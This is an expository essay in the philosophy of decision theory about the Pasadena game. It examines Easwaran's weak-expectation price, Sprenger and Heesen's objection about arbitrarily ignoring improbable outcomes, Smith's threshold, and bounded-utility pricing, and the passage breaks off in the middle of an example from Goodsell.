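# Sprenger and Heesen's objection to pricing the Pasadena game by its weak expectation

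## The Pasadena game and how Easwaran prices it

The Pasadena game is a coin-tossing gamble that the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek presented in *Vexing expectations* (2004) as a problem for decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose under uncertainty. Decision theorists normally price a gamble at its expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. The Pasadena game has no expected value because the sum depends on the order of addition. In *Strong and weak expectations* (2008), Kenny Easwaran proposed using the weak expectation instead, which is roughly the figure that a player's average winnings come close to over many plays. Jan Sprenger and Remco Heesen objected in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations* (2011) that this substitute rests on an arbitrary choice of which improbable outcomes to ignore.

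The price of one play is the guaranteed amount of money that an agent values exactly as much as the gamble. Nover and Hájek treat every dollar as one unit of utility (value to the player), so the ten-billionth dollar is worth as much as the first.

### A sum with no fixed total

The player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss k, the player wins 2^k/k dollars when k is odd and pays 2^k/k dollars when k is even. The chance that the first heads comes on toss k is 1/2^k, so each payoff times its probability is 1/k for odd k and -1/k for even k. The Altadena game, also from Nover and Hájek, is the same game with every payoff raised by $1.

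| First heads on toss | Probability | Pasadena payoff (dollars) | Pasadena payoff × probability | Altadena payoff (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +2.67 | +1/3 | +3.67 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 | −3 |
| 5 | 1/32 | +6.40 | +1/5 | +7.40 |
| 6 | 1/64 | −10.67 | −1/6 | −9.67 |

The sum of the Pasadena game's weighted payoffs depends on the order in which they are added. In the order of the tosses, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges to ln 2, about 0.69, which suggests that the game is worth 69 cents. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, add the same terms, each exactly once, but with two gains for each loss, (1 + 1/3 − 1/2) + (1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4) + …, and get 1.5 ln 2, about 1.04. With one gain for every four losses, the sum is 0.

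Reordering the terms can produce any total because the gains alone, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, add up to infinity, and so do the losses alone. To reach a given target, we can add gains until the running total passes it, then losses until the total falls back below it, then gains again, and so on. There are always enough gains and losses left to cross the target again, and because the terms keep shrinking, the overshoots shrink too and the total converges to the target. Other orders send the total to plus or minus infinity. A sum is well defined only if every order gives the same total, which requires the gains or the losses to have a finite sum. Here both sums are infinite, so the Pasadena game has no expected value.

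The much older St Petersburg game raises a different problem. It pays 2^k dollars when the first heads comes on toss k. Each payoff weighted by its probability is 1, and none is negative, so the total is infinite in any order. An agent who maximises expected value would therefore pay millions for one play, which seems absurd, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* treats this as at least an apparent counterexample to maximising expected value. But an infinite value does rank the game above every sure sum, while the Pasadena game's undefined value gives it no ranking against any of them. According to *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), an agent who goes by expected value may therefore choose either $100 or one play of the Pasadena game, and the same holds if the $100 is replaced by a sure gain or loss of a million.

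Nover and Hájek deny that any order of the outcomes is privileged, and they seem to be right. The player gets a single payoff, and a machine that drew one outcome in a single step, with the same probabilities, would offer the same gamble without any tosses to order the outcomes by. This counts against treating toss order as the natural order and 69 cents as the right price. Alan Baker (2007) goes some way toward that view in *Putting Expectations in Order*, holding that standard decision theory is rightly sensitive to order.

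### The Altadena game and Fine's result

The Altadena game pays $1 more than the Pasadena game in every outcome, so it ought to be worth more. This follows from the principle of dominance, which says that a gamble is better than another if it pays more in every outcome, and which requires no summing. Expected values can't give the same ranking because both are undefined. Wilkinson (2024), in *Flummoxing expectations*, cites the pair as a case where expected utility theory yields no comparison although the right one seems obvious.

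The theory's standard axioms don't settle the matter. Terrence Fine proved in 2008 that an agent can assign any finite values to the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games without violating these axioms. For example, an agent could consistently value the Pasadena game at $100 and the Altadena game at minus $100. Roughly, this is because the axioms tie the value of a mixture of gambles to the values of the gambles in it only when the mixture is finite, and no finite mixture of gambles with finite expected values is equivalent to the Pasadena game.

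Hájek and Nover (2008), in *Complex Expectations*, read Fine's theorem as a reductio of the standard theory. They argue that if the axioms permit a preference for the Pasadena game over the Altadena game, then decision theory needs new axioms. Adding a dominance axiom would require a player to prefer the Altadena game, but it wouldn't determine a price for the Pasadena game, so the player still wouldn't know whether to pay 50 cents for it.

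### The weak expectation

Easwaran gets a price by looking at the average payoff over many plays. Let S_n be the total payoff of n independent plays of a game. The game's weak expectation is the number μ such that, for every margin δ greater than 0, the probability that S_n/n differs from μ by δ or more tends to 0 as n grows. So for any margin, however small, and any probability below 1, however close to 1, the average of n plays has at least that probability of falling within that margin of μ, for every large enough n.

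Easwaran showed that the Pasadena game's weak expectation, μ, is ln 2. In simulations that Sprenger and Heesen plot, the average payoff typically ends up near $0.69 for the Pasadena game and near $1.69 for the Altadena game.

Probability theorists call this convergence in probability. A gamble with an ordinary finite expected value also has a stronger property, convergence with probability one, which means that in a single endless run of plays the running average has probability 1 of settling down to the expected value. As Vallentyne and Lauwers explain, the stronger kind concerns the probability that the averages have a limit, while the weaker kind concerns the limit of a sequence of probabilities, one for each n. The stronger kind of convergence to a finite number requires an ordinary expected value, which the Pasadena game lacks. Easwaran proved that, with probability one, the game's running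 average eventually rises above any given level and also eventually falls below any given level.

These two facts are compatible because large shifts in the average keep happening but become increasingly rare. The chance that play number n alone wins or loses more than n dollars, enough to shift the average by a dollar, is of the order of 1/(n log₂ n). These chances shrink as n grows, but their sum over all n is infinite, and when independent events have probabilities with an infinite sum, infinitely many of them happen with probability one. The same is true of shifts of $10 or $1,000, in either direction. The shifts are so far apart, though, that after any one large number of plays, fixed in advance, the average is very probably near 69 cents.

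Not every game has a weak expectation. Vallentyne and Lauwers give a two-part test from the probability textbooks of Feller and Durrett. In this test, X is the payoff of one play.

1. As x grows, x × P(|X| > x) must tend to 0, where P(|X| > x) is the probability that the payoff, win or loss, is larger than x.
2. Truncate the game at x, which means setting every payoff larger than x in size to zero, and take the expected value of what is left. As x grows, these truncated expected values must converge to a finite number. That number is the weak expectation.

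Over n plays, the chance that at least one payoff exceeds n dollars in absolute value, and so moves the average by more than a dollar, is at most n × P(|X| > n), and very close to it when that product is small. The first condition requires the product to approach zero as n grows. Otherwise, the risk of a single payoff moving the average this much would not vanish, however many times the game was played.

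For the Pasadena game, let x be 2^m/m, the size of the payoff at toss m, for any m from 2 upwards. A larger payoff requires the first heads to come after toss m, which has probability 1/2^m. The product of x and this probability is therefore 1/m, which tends to 0. Between one payoff size and the next the product rises, but never above 2/(m + 1). Truncating at the same point leaves 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − … up to the term of size 1/m, which converges to ln 2, so the game meets both conditions. As Vallentyne and Lauwers observe, truncation in effect adds up the weighted payoffs in increasing order of payoff size, so the method still uses a particular order of summation. That order follows from how averages of many plays behave, and Easwaran doesn't stipulate it.

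The Altadena game also has a weak expectation. Its extra dollar does not change the limit of the first product. It raises each truncated expected value by $1 times the probability of the payoffs kept after truncation, and that probability tends to 1. The weak expectation is therefore 1 + ln 2, about $1.69, which is exactly a dollar more than for the Pasadena game, as dominance suggests it should be.

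In a symmetric St Petersburg game, the size of the payoff is 2^k dollars, as before, and a second fair coin decides whether the player wins it or pays it. The second condition holds because every truncated expected value is 0, which makes 0 look like the obvious price. The first condition fails because the probability of a payoff larger than 2^m is 1/2^m, and the product of 2^m and that probability is 1 for every m. The chance that some payoff exceeds a million dollars in a million plays is about 85%, and the chance that some payoff exceeds a trillion dollars in a trillion plays is about 84%. The average never settles, even in probability. Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, notes that Easwaran's principle assigns no value to some symmetric gambles of this sort.

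Goodsell also discusses Bartha's Arroyo game. With probability 1/(n(n + 1)), the player wins n + 1 if n is odd or loses n + 1 if n is even. The weighted payoffs are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, the same series as in the Pasadena game, but the Arroyo game has no weak expectation because x × P(|X| > x) stays at about 1. So Easwaran's proposal is more demanding than a rule to add the terms in their natural order.

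### How slowly the average settles

The Pasadena game passes the first condition only narrowly. The product is about 1/m, where m is the number of tosses, and m grows only with the logarithm of the payoff, so the product shrinks slowly as the payoff grows.

In a million plays, a single payoff moves the average by more than $1 if it is larger than $1 million. That requires the first heads to come on toss 25 or later, since the payoff is about $699,000 at toss 24 and about $1.34 million at toss 25. The probability is 1/2^24 per play, which gives a 5.8% chance of at least one such payoff in a million plays. In a trillion plays, the payoff has to exceed $1 trillion, which requires the first heads to come on toss 46 or later, and the chance of at least one such payoff is 2.8%. Playing a million times as long has roughly halved the risk. The risk first falls to 1% at about 1.3 × 10^28 plays, which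 at one play per second would take far longer than the age of the universe, about 4 × 10^17 seconds.

Even without the giant payoffs, the average payoff varies noticeably over many plays. If the game is truncated at $1 million, the average of a million plays has a standard deviation of about 25 cents. If it is truncated at $1 trillion, the average of a trillion plays has a standard deviation of about 19 cents. In a gamble with finite variance, a millionfold increase in plays would cut the standard deviation of the average by a factor of 1,000.

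These illustrative figures give us reason to doubt that an actual gambler would live to see the long run. They refute nothing, because the weak expectation is defined only by a limit, however slowly it is approached.

### From many plays to one

Easwaran's argument for using the weak expectation as a price starts from repeated play. Suppose someone buys play after play at a price p that is higher than μ. After n plays the buyer's net result is n × (S_n/n − p). To be ahead, the buyer needs an average that exceeds μ by more than the gap between p and μ, and the probability of that tends to 0. In the words that Sprenger and Heesen quote from Easwaran, such a buyer has "a very high probability of ending up behind". A seller who keeps selling below μ is in the same position. (Very high takes a while. At $1 a play, 31 cents too much, a buyer of a million Pasadena games still has roughly one chance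 in ten of being ahead.)

Easwaran concludes that an agent deciding about a single play should also go by the weak expectation, since anyone who keeps overpaying will very probably lose in the long run. Sprenger and Heesen explain the reasoning as follows. The plays are independent and indistinguishable, so if ln 2 is the right price for the average, some property of the individual game must make it right. They call the resulting principle the Weak Expectation Rule, which values a game at its weak expectation. The rule is attractive because it extends the standard theory without contradicting it, since the weak expectation equals the ordinary expected value whenever the latter exists and is finite. It also ranks the Altadena game above the Pasadena game and assigns a value to each.

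The argument from repeated play has a premise about someone who plays an enormous number of times, but its conclusion is about someone who plays once. The same gap appears when people defend expected value for ordinary gambles by appeal to the long run, but there the standard axioms also support expected value for single choices. Fine's theorem shows that the axioms are compatible with any finite price for the Pasadena game, so the argument from repeated play has to justify the price on its own.

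Easwaran claims only that "it might be reasonable to believe" that the long-run payout of repeated plays constrains the value of an individual game, and concedes that some games without an ordinary expected value have no weak expectation either. Hájek and Nover discussed the proposal in the same year, and by Sprenger and Heesen's account neither they nor Easwaran reached a final verdict on it. Sprenger and Heesen object to the proposal's reliance on "very high probability". To get from that to a price, an agent has to ignore the remaining, improbable outcomes, and they see no principled way to decide which improbable outcomes an agent may ignore.

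## Testing the price: which improbable outcomes may be ignored?

Suppose Easwaran's repeated buyer pays 80 cents for each play of the Pasadena game. After enough plays, the average payoff is within 10 cents of ln 2 (about 69 cents), except with some small probability ε. In those exceptional cases, the average payoff could be anything, including an enormous gain for the buyer. Sprenger and Heesen argue that the convergence supports a price of ln 2 only if the agent may ignore outcomes whose total probability is below ε.

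Sprenger and Heesen grant that ignoring improbable outcomes sounds reasonable at first. People cross the street although a reckless driver might kill them, and they board planes that might crash. The agent can also make ε as small as she likes. But even if she may ignore some improbable outcomes, she still has to decide which ones, and in these games the choice affects the price.

### Ignoring one end of the averaged game

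The argument uses the averaged game, a single gamble that pays S_n/n, the average of n plays. Given ε, let n be large enough for the argument from repeated play to work, and let M⁻ be a payoff so low that the average falls below it with probability less than ε. By the reasoning behind the Weak Expectation Rule, the agent may ignore every outcome below M⁻, for instance by setting its payoff to zero. Losses are then bounded, but the probability-weighted gains still add up to infinity, so the modified game has an expected value of plus infinity, like the St Petersburg game.

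The agent could just as well pick a payoff M⁺ so high that the average exceeds it with probability less than ε, and ignore everything above it. Then the gains are limited, the probability-weighted losses add up to infinity, and the expected value is minus infinity. Both times she has used the same permission to ignore improbable outcomes, with the same ε and the same game. Ignoring other improbable sets gives values in between.

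Sprenger and Heesen conclude that "there is no privileged negligible set of outcomes", just as Nover and Hájek had found no privileged order of summation. Sprenger and Heesen keep the coin, payoffs and probabilities fixed and argue that the game's price varies with which outcomes the agent ignores. They do not argue that a slightly altered game would have a very different weak expectation.

Ignoring outcomes is only partly like changing the order of summation. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Nover and Hájek imagine the payoffs written on a stack of cards, one for each outcome. If someone drops the cards and restacks them in a different order, the game is the same. But an agent who ignores outcomes throws cards away, which leaves a different game. She needs a reason to value the full game by the smaller one, and a reason to discard these cards and not others.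 If anything, this makes the rule harder to defend.

### Why the argument covers every such game

Sprenger and Heesen extend the objection to every game that has a weak expectation but no strong one. The extension requires that the weighted gains and the weighted losses of such a game each add up to infinity, and that averaging n plays doesn't change this. Both facts have short proofs.

If the gains had an infinite sum and the losses a finite one, the expected value of the game truncated at payoff size x would go to infinity as x grew, because the gains' contribution would grow without limit while the losses' contribution could never exceed their finite total. But a game has a weak expectation only if its truncated expected values converge to a finite number, by the second condition of the test in the previous section. The same reasoning rules out infinite losses with finite gains. If both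 sums were finite, the game would have a strong expectation.

For the averaged game, let X be the payoff of the first play and R the total of the other n − 1 plays. For some positive number b, R is at least −b with probability at least 1/2, and when it is, the average is at least (X − b)/n. Since R is independent of X, the weighted gains of the averaged game add up to at least half of the weighted gains of (X − b)/n. Subtracting b from every payoff lowers the sum of the gains by at most b, and dividing by n can't make an infinite sum finite, so the averaged game's gains also add up to infinity. By the same argument with the signs reversed, so do its losses.

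Averaging makes extreme results rarer, but the average of a trillion Pasadena plays, like a single play, has no expected value.

### One play in figures

Sprenger and Heesen give no numerical example, but a single play can illustrate the effect. The first heads comes after toss 10 with probability 1/1,024, and in each case below the agent ignores outcomes whose total probability is no greater than that.

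| What the agent ignores | Probability ignored | Expected value of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Everything after toss 10 | 1/1,024 | $0.65 |
| Only the losses after toss 10 | 1/3,072 | plus infinity |
| Only the gains after toss 10 | 1/1,536 | minus infinity |
| The losses after toss 10 and everything after toss 149 | just over 1/3,072 | $2.00 |
| The gains after toss 10 and everything after toss 38 | just over 1/1,536 | $0.01 |

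In the $2.00 case, the first ten tosses contribute about $0.65 and the gains on the odd-numbered tosses from 11 to 149 contribute about $1.35.

An agent can reach any other price in the same way. To get a price above 65 cents, she ignores all losses after toss 10 and goes through the later gains in order, keeping each one that doesn't push the total past her target. The total converges to the target for the same reason as when the terms are reordered. To get a price below 65 cents, she ignores all gains after toss 10 and selects from the later losses in the same way.

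A smaller ε doesn't help. The outcomes after toss 100 have a total probability of less than 10^−30. If the agent may ignore only those, she can still get an expectation of plus infinity by ignoring just the losses among them, or a price of about $2.00 by also ignoring the gains after roughly toss 1,380.

### Cutting gains and losses at different sizes

These examples remove outcomes toss by toss. The weak expectation instead corresponds to truncating gains and losses at the same size T and letting T grow. The result changes if the cutoffs for gains and losses are far enough apart.

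Suppose the agent sets to zero all losses larger than T and all gains larger than T². The probability of what she ignores still tends to zero as T grows. Payoffs nearly double with each toss, so reaching T² takes about twice as many tosses as reaching T. If she keeps losses up to about toss m, she keeps gains up to about toss 2m. The extra gains add 1/k to the price for each odd k between m and 2m, and the sum of these terms tends to half of ln 2. The price therefore tends to 1.5 ln 2, about $1.04, the value Vallentyne and Lauwers got by adding two gains for every loss. With T at $1 million, the agent keeps losses through toss 24 and gains through toss 45, and the price is $1.00.

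The effect of a milder imbalance disappears as T grows. If she cuts gains at 10 times T, she keeps only a few extra tosses however large T is, and the weighted payoffs of those tosses shrink toward zero. The price is about 75 cents when T is $1 million and 73 cents when T is $1 trillion, and it tends to ln 2. The limit is the same for any fixed multiple of T.

So a defender of the weak expectation can let the cutoffs for gains and losses differ, even by a factor of a thousand. But she has to rule out pairs such as T and T², and the permission to ignore improbable outcomes doesn't do that.

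### Two replies

One of the two replies Sprenger and Heesen consider is that their argument fixes a single number of plays, n, whereas the convergence holds for every n beyond some point. They answer that the problems at one n recur at every larger n. They are right, because the proof above works for any number of plays.

The other reply is that an agent who cuts only the losses, or only the gains, is biased, and that an unbiased agent would discount very high and very low payoffs evenly. A rule from Pruss (2022) does this by replacing all utilities above an upper limit with that limit, and all utilities below a lower limit with the lower one. If we set the limits so that the Pasadena game passes each with probability at most 1/1,024, the price is about 65 cents, and it tends to ln 2 as that probability shrinks.

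Sprenger and Heesen answer that the demand for even-handedness begs the question. The defender set out to show that the weak expectation is the right price because improbable outcomes don't matter. If she adds that the agent must ignore them evenly, she assumes that one way of ignoring outcomes is privileged, which is the point in dispute.

The charge is fair against someone who relies only on the permission to ignore improbable outcomes. It has less force against someone with an independent reason for even-handedness, such as a principle that gains and losses of equal size should count symmetrically. Even-handedness is also less vague than it might seem, since cutting off gains and losses at the same toss, payoff size or tail probability gives ln 2 in the limit for the Pasadena game. But this agreement doesn't show that an agent has to use an even-handed procedure.

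### Where the remaining game lands

Sprenger and Heesen don't consider how little the averaged game's likely payoff changes when the agent ignores one end of it. Setting the averages below M⁻ to zero changes the payoff with probability less than ε, so for large n the payoff is still within any chosen margin of ln 2 with probability at least 1 − 2ε. The same is true if she ignores the top end. If she pays 80 cents a play, she will very probably lose money over many plays, both in the full game and in either trimmed game. Sprenger and Heesen get an infinite value only when they take the expected value of a trimmed game.

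Easwaran's argument can skip that step and go directly from the fact that the average is very probably close to ln 2 to a price of ln 2. The average can't very probably be close to two different numbers, so this route gives one price, whichever improbable outcomes the agent ignores. The objection therefore shows that we can't derive the Weak Expectation Rule's price by ignoring improbable outcomes and then applying ordinary expected value. It doesn't show that the rule itself gives several prices.

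The direct route needs its own justification, though, and it fails as a general principle. A ticket with one chance in a billion of winning $1 trillion will almost certainly pay nothing, yet its expected value and its price under the Weak Expectation Rule are both $1,000. A defender of the rule therefore can't hold that a gamble is always worth what it will very probably pay, and has to restrict the principle to averages over sufficiently many plays.

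This restriction makes sense for ordinary games, because the improbable outcomes of the average contribute very little to its expected value. Take the average of n rolls of a die that pays between $1 and $6. If the agent sets outcomes with a total probability below 1/1,000 to zero, she lowers the expected value of $3.50 by less than one cent, whichever outcomes she picks. Similarly, for any game with a finite expected value, we can choose an ε small enough that the choice of what to ignore barely matters for any n. In the averaged Pasadena game, that choice can make an infinite difference for every ε and every n. This part of the objection therefore survives, because the defender can't justify ignoring improbable outcomes as a harmless approximation.

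### Smith's threshold for negligible probabilities

Three years after Sprenger and Heesen's paper, Nicholas J. J. Smith defended a more disciplined way of ignoring outcomes. In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), he argued that rationality doesn't require agents to take account of outcomes of arbitrarily low probability, and that truncating gambles to leave out such outcomes solves the Pasadena problem. He accepted that the value of a gamble then doesn't always depend only on the values and probabilities of its outcomes, but argued that this violation of compositionality is limited.

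According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith's principle of Rationally Negligible Probabilities is that for any lottery in any decision problem an agent faces, there is some ε above zero such that the agent "need not consider" outcomes with a probability below ε. Smith argues that practical norms come with a tolerance. Decision theory already requires agents to ignore outcomes of probability zero, and since nobody can be required to be infinitely precise, an agent who ignores outcomes with probabilities sufficiently close to zero also satisfies the norm. The threshold can differ between lotteries, because with a single threshold an agent might ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million events. Smith also raises the probabilities of the remaining outcomes so that they add up to one, whereas Sprenger and Heesen set the ignored payoffs to zero.

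Ignoring every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, whether a gain or a loss, works fairly well for the Pasadena game. A threshold of 1/1,024 keeps the first ten tosses and gives a price of 65 cents, whether or not the agent scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed disregarding probabilities of 1/10,000 or less, because a healthy man of 56 disregards the chance of dying within a day. His threshold keeps 13 tosses and gives about 73 cents. A threshold of one in a billion gives about 71 cents. The choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it changes the price by only a few cents. The method also ranks the Altadena game above the Pasadena game, even if the agent uses a different threshold for each. As long as she keeps at least the first two tosses of both games, the Pasadena game is priced below $1 and the Altadena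 game above it.

Whether this answers Sprenger and Heesen depends on whether agents *must* ignore everything below the threshold. Smith's principle only permits them to. An agent who ignores the losses after toss 10 but counts the gains ignores nothing above ε, so the principle as stated allows her to value the game at plus infinity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent facing the St Petersburg game can likewise accept Smith's principle, ignore nothing, and pay a fortune to play. It adds that a requirement would be harder to defend than a permission, because in an idealised game like this one the agent can be as precise as she likes.

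The encyclopedia also cites Hájek's 2014 critique, a reply to Smith that discusses the role of small probabilities and idealisation in decision theory and the idea that practical norms allow tolerance. Idealisation is a difficulty for Smith because the Pasadena game is a problem about ideal agents. Real agents have good reasons to round off, such as limited time and uncertain estimates, but the probabilities in the game are exact and the ideal agent can compute with all of them. Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that Smith's principle, combined with a consistency principle that Smith also accepts, sometimes leads agents to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

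Even if we were required to ignore every outcome with a probability below ε, it would still be unclear what counts as one outcome. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes two commanders, Boris and Doris, who have an absolute duty not to kill civilians and who each want to test a missile. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning. Boris's would then hit a building with 100 people in it. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, with 99 and 101 people in them, and the chance of hitting each is 0.2%. With a threshold of 0.3%, Boris may not fire, but Doris may, because each of her possible disasters falls below the threshold.

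The same trick works on the Pasadena game. Suppose that after a win on toss k, the organiser tosses the coin k more times and adds a different fraction of a cent for each possible sequence. Every gain then splits into 2^k outcomes with a probability of 1/4^k each, while each loss remains a single outcome. A threshold of 1/1,024 now keeps the gains only through toss 5 but the losses through toss 10, and the price falls from 65 cents to about 39, although no payoff has changed by as much as a cent. Choosing a smaller ε for this lottery doesn't restore the old price, because the agent still keeps the losses for about twice as many tosses as the gains. As ε shrinks, the price tends to half of ln 2, about 35 cents.

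A threshold on the total probability of each tail, as in the version of Pruss's rule above, avoids this problem because splitting an outcome into near-identical parts barely changes the tail. But such a rule needs a threshold for each end. If the agent cuts off the losses at a tail probability of ε and the gains at ε², the price again tends to 1.5 ln 2. She therefore still needs a reason to treat the two ends alike.

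## Pricing the game with bounded utility

Sprenger and Heesen propose replacing the Weak Expectation Rule with bounded utility. If there is a limit to how much any payoff can matter to an agent, she can price the Pasadena game without ignoring any outcome. They drop the assumption that every dollar is worth one unit of utility and give each agent a value function v, which maps money to utility. This function is continuous, so utility never jumps; strictly increasing, so more money is always better; and bounded, so utility stays between −C and C for some finite number C.

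The agent multiplies the utility of each payoff by its probability and adds up the results to get the expected utility E[v(X)]. Her price is the sure amount of money that has this utility, v⁻¹(E[v(X)]). The order of addition no longer matters because the absolute values of the weighted utilities add up to at most C.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea of bounded utility goes back at least to 1728, when the mathematician Cramér wrote that twenty million coins are worth no more to a sensible person than ten million. Sprenger and Heesen need only the weaker assumption that an extra dollar always adds some utility, but the difference in utility between $10^50 and $10^100 is negligible.

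### Reasons for a bound, and its costs

One reason to bound utility is the St Petersburg game, which has an infinite expected value, although Sprenger and Heesen estimate that most people wouldn't pay more than $25 for it. A bounded utility function gives the game a finite price, and would do so whatever the payoffs were. A logarithmic function also gives it a finite price, but the expected utility becomes infinite again if the payoffs grow fast enough.

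Sprenger and Heesen cite a 1977 paper by the economist Robert Aumann for another reason to bound utility. If utility has no upper limit, then for any chance of winning, even 1 in 10^100, some prize is so good that an agent should risk a long and happy life, and everything else she values, for that chance of getting it. Aumann held that no rational agent would accept such a gamble.

Bounded utility also restores dominance for single plays. The Altadena game pays a dollar more than the Pasadena game in every outcome, which gives each outcome a higher utility. Since both games now have an expected utility, the Altadena game's is higher.

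Sprenger and Heesen acknowledge that bounding utility has two apparent drawbacks. It makes the problem trivial, because every game then has an ordinary expected utility and the Pasadena game loses the feature that made it puzzling. It also makes the game's price depend on the person.

Suppose Ana has the value function v(x) = x/(1 + |x|) and Ben has v(x) = x/(100 + |x|). Both functions stay between −1 and 1, but Ana gets a utility of 1/2 from winning $1, while Ben has to win $100 to get the same utility. For Ana, the probability-weighted utilities of the Pasadena game are 1/3 − 1/6 + 1/11 − 1/20 + …, which add up to about 0.225. The sure amount with that utility is 0.225/(1 − 0.225), or 29 cents. The same method gives the other prices.

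| One play of | Ana's price | Ben's price |
|---|---|---|
| Pasadena game | $0.29 | $0.68 |
| Altadena game | $0.47 | $1.65 |
| St Petersburg game | $3.25 | $6.57 |

Ana and Ben both rank the Altadena game above the Pasadena game, but Ben would pay 97 cents for the extra dollar it offers and Ana only 18. Ana would pay so little because most of the payoffs are wins or losses of $2 or more, and an extra dollar matters much less to her when the win or loss is that large.

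### The agreement theorem

Sprenger and Heesen answer both worries with a theorem about the averaged game, S_n/n. For any game with a weak expectation μ, and any finite group of agents with bounded, continuous, strictly increasing value functions, every agent's price for the averaged game tends to μ as n grows. The convergence is uniform, so for any margin there is one number of plays beyond which all the agents' prices lie within that margin of μ. The prices converge to ln 2, about 69 cents, for the Pasadena game and to 1 + ln 2 for the Altadena game.

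The proof splits the possible averages into those close to μ and the rest.

1. Choose a small amount of utility, d. Since v is continuous, there is a range of payoffs around μ in which utility differs from v(μ) by at most d.
2. Choose a small probability, ε. Since μ is the weak expectation, the average falls outside this range with probability at most ε for every large enough n.
3. Outside the range the average could be anything, but two utilities between −C and C can't differ by more than 2C.

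Together these give

|E[v(S_n/n)] − v(μ)| ≤ (1 − ε) × d + ε × 2C.

We can make the right-hand side as small as we like by choosing d and ε first and then a large enough n. The expected utility therefore tends to v(μ). The inverse of v is continuous too, so the price tends to μ. For a group, we use the largest C and the narrowest range that any member needs. In an infinite group the ranges could shrink toward zero, so the theorem covers only finite groups.

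An agent who values every dollar equally has no bound C on her utility, so her improbable gains and losses each add up to infinity, however small their total probability ε is. An agent with a bounded value function also counts the improbable outcomes in full, but together they can't change her expected utility by more than ε × 2C. She doesn't have to decide which of them to ignore, so the arbitrariness objection doesn't apply to her.

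Ana needs far more plays than Ben. For the average of a million Pasadena games, Ben's price is already about 69 cents, while Ana's is about 61. Her gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of plays, so cutting it to a tenth takes a number of plays with roughly ten times as many digits.

The worth of a single play depends heavily on how an agent values very large wins and losses, and Sprenger and Heesen think agents can rationally differ about that. They therefore don't regard the lasting disagreement about single plays as a defect. They agree with Easwaran that ln 2 is the rational price for the repeated, averaged game, but think he is wrong to extend that price to a single play.

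### The average and the total

Someone who plays a million times receives the total, not the average. In a footnote, Sprenger and Heesen note that the agents disagree on a price for the total, because bounded utility isn't proportional to money. A million Pasadena games will typically pay several hundred thousand dollars in total, yet Ana values them no more than a sure $9.50 or so, and Ben about $950. Any total that large gives either of them almost the maximum utility, and a large loss gives almost the minimum. Each agent's price therefore depends almost entirely on the chance that the total is negative, which is a little under 5%.

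As n grows, agents with bounded utility come to agree on whether to buy n plays at p dollars each. If p is below μ, the probability that the buyer's net result exceeds any fixed sum tends to 1, so her expected utility approaches the top of her scale and she buys. If p is above μ, her expected utility approaches the bottom and she refuses. Easwaran's advice to the repeated buyer is therefore right for these agents, given enough plays.

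As a result, Ana would pay $500,000 for a million plays, but if she already had those plays for free, she would swap them for a sure $10. She can do both because her utility has a floor, so losing $500,000 is hardly worse for her than losing $1,000. The theorem requires such a floor, and a strictly increasing utility function that is bounded below can't be risk-averse everywhere, so every agent the theorem covers must at some point prefer gambling on a larger loss to accepting a smaller one for certain. For example, Ana would rather take an even chance of losing $100 than lose $10 for sure.

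### Disagreement at any fixed number of plays

In the theorem, we fix the group first and then let n grow. If we instead fix n first, we can find an agent with a bounded value function whose price is as high as we like. Sprenger and Heesen don't draw this consequence, but it has a short proof.

For any n and any target price P, an agent with a bounded value function can have a price above P for the averaged game. Suppose she values money dollar for dollar between a loss of $1 and a gain of H, and her value function flattens out beyond both points, adding less than one further unit of utility at either end. Losses can then lower her expected utility by at most 2. The gains of the averaged game add up to infinity, as the previous section showed, so a large enough H makes the gains up to H contribute more than P + 2. Her expected utility is then above P. If H is also larger than P, the utility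 of P dollars is P, so her price is above P. By the same argument, an agent whose value function flattens out much later for losses than for gains can have a price as low as we like.

Suppose the game is played once and the value function is almost flat beyond the two points. An agent who values gains dollar for dollar up to about $18.5 million prices the game at about $2.01. Raising that ceiling to $10^50 raises her price only to $2.88, and a price of $10 would require a ceiling with about 80 million digits. An agent with that ceiling meets the conditions of the theorem, but she is no more realistic than one with unbounded utility. So for value functions of this kind, the disagreement is unlimited in principle but grows very slowly with the ceiling.

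### Payoffs in utility

A natural objection to this approach is that it prices a different game. Nover and Hájek equated dollars with units of utility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia states the Pasadena game's payoffs directly in those units, whatever prizes or penalties are needed to provide them. A value function for money is then irrelevant. Nobody could offer this game to an agent with bounded utility, because from some toss onwards no prize would be good enough. In their original paper, Nover and Hájek considered restricting decision theory to bounded utility and rejected the idea.

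Sprenger and Heesen reply that we may not be able to speak consistently about rational decisions in games like the Pasadena game at all. They accept that they must then show that bounded utility does more than remove the paradox, and they offer the theorem as proof.

The theorem answers the charge of triviality, since it isn't obvious that agents who disagree about one play must come to agree about the average. The other half of the reply is weaker. The arbitrariness objection defeats one way of justifying a price under unbounded utility, but it doesn't show that unbounded utility is incoherent. The observation that $10^50 already buys everything a person could want applies only to things money can buy. Aumann pointed out, in a passage the encyclopedia quotes, that the prizes needn't be commodities and might be religious, aesthetic or emotional experiences.

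A bound on everything an agent values has troubling results of its own. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, adapts an argument by the philosopher Vann McGee. Suppose the utility of happy lives has an upper limit, and that n happy lives come very close to it. Compare two gambles, each decided by a fair coin:

- On heads, there is one happy person, who gets an extra chocolate bar. On tails, 100n people are born, but only n survive infancy to live happily.
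- On heads, there is one happy person without the chocolate bar. On tails, all 100n people live happily.

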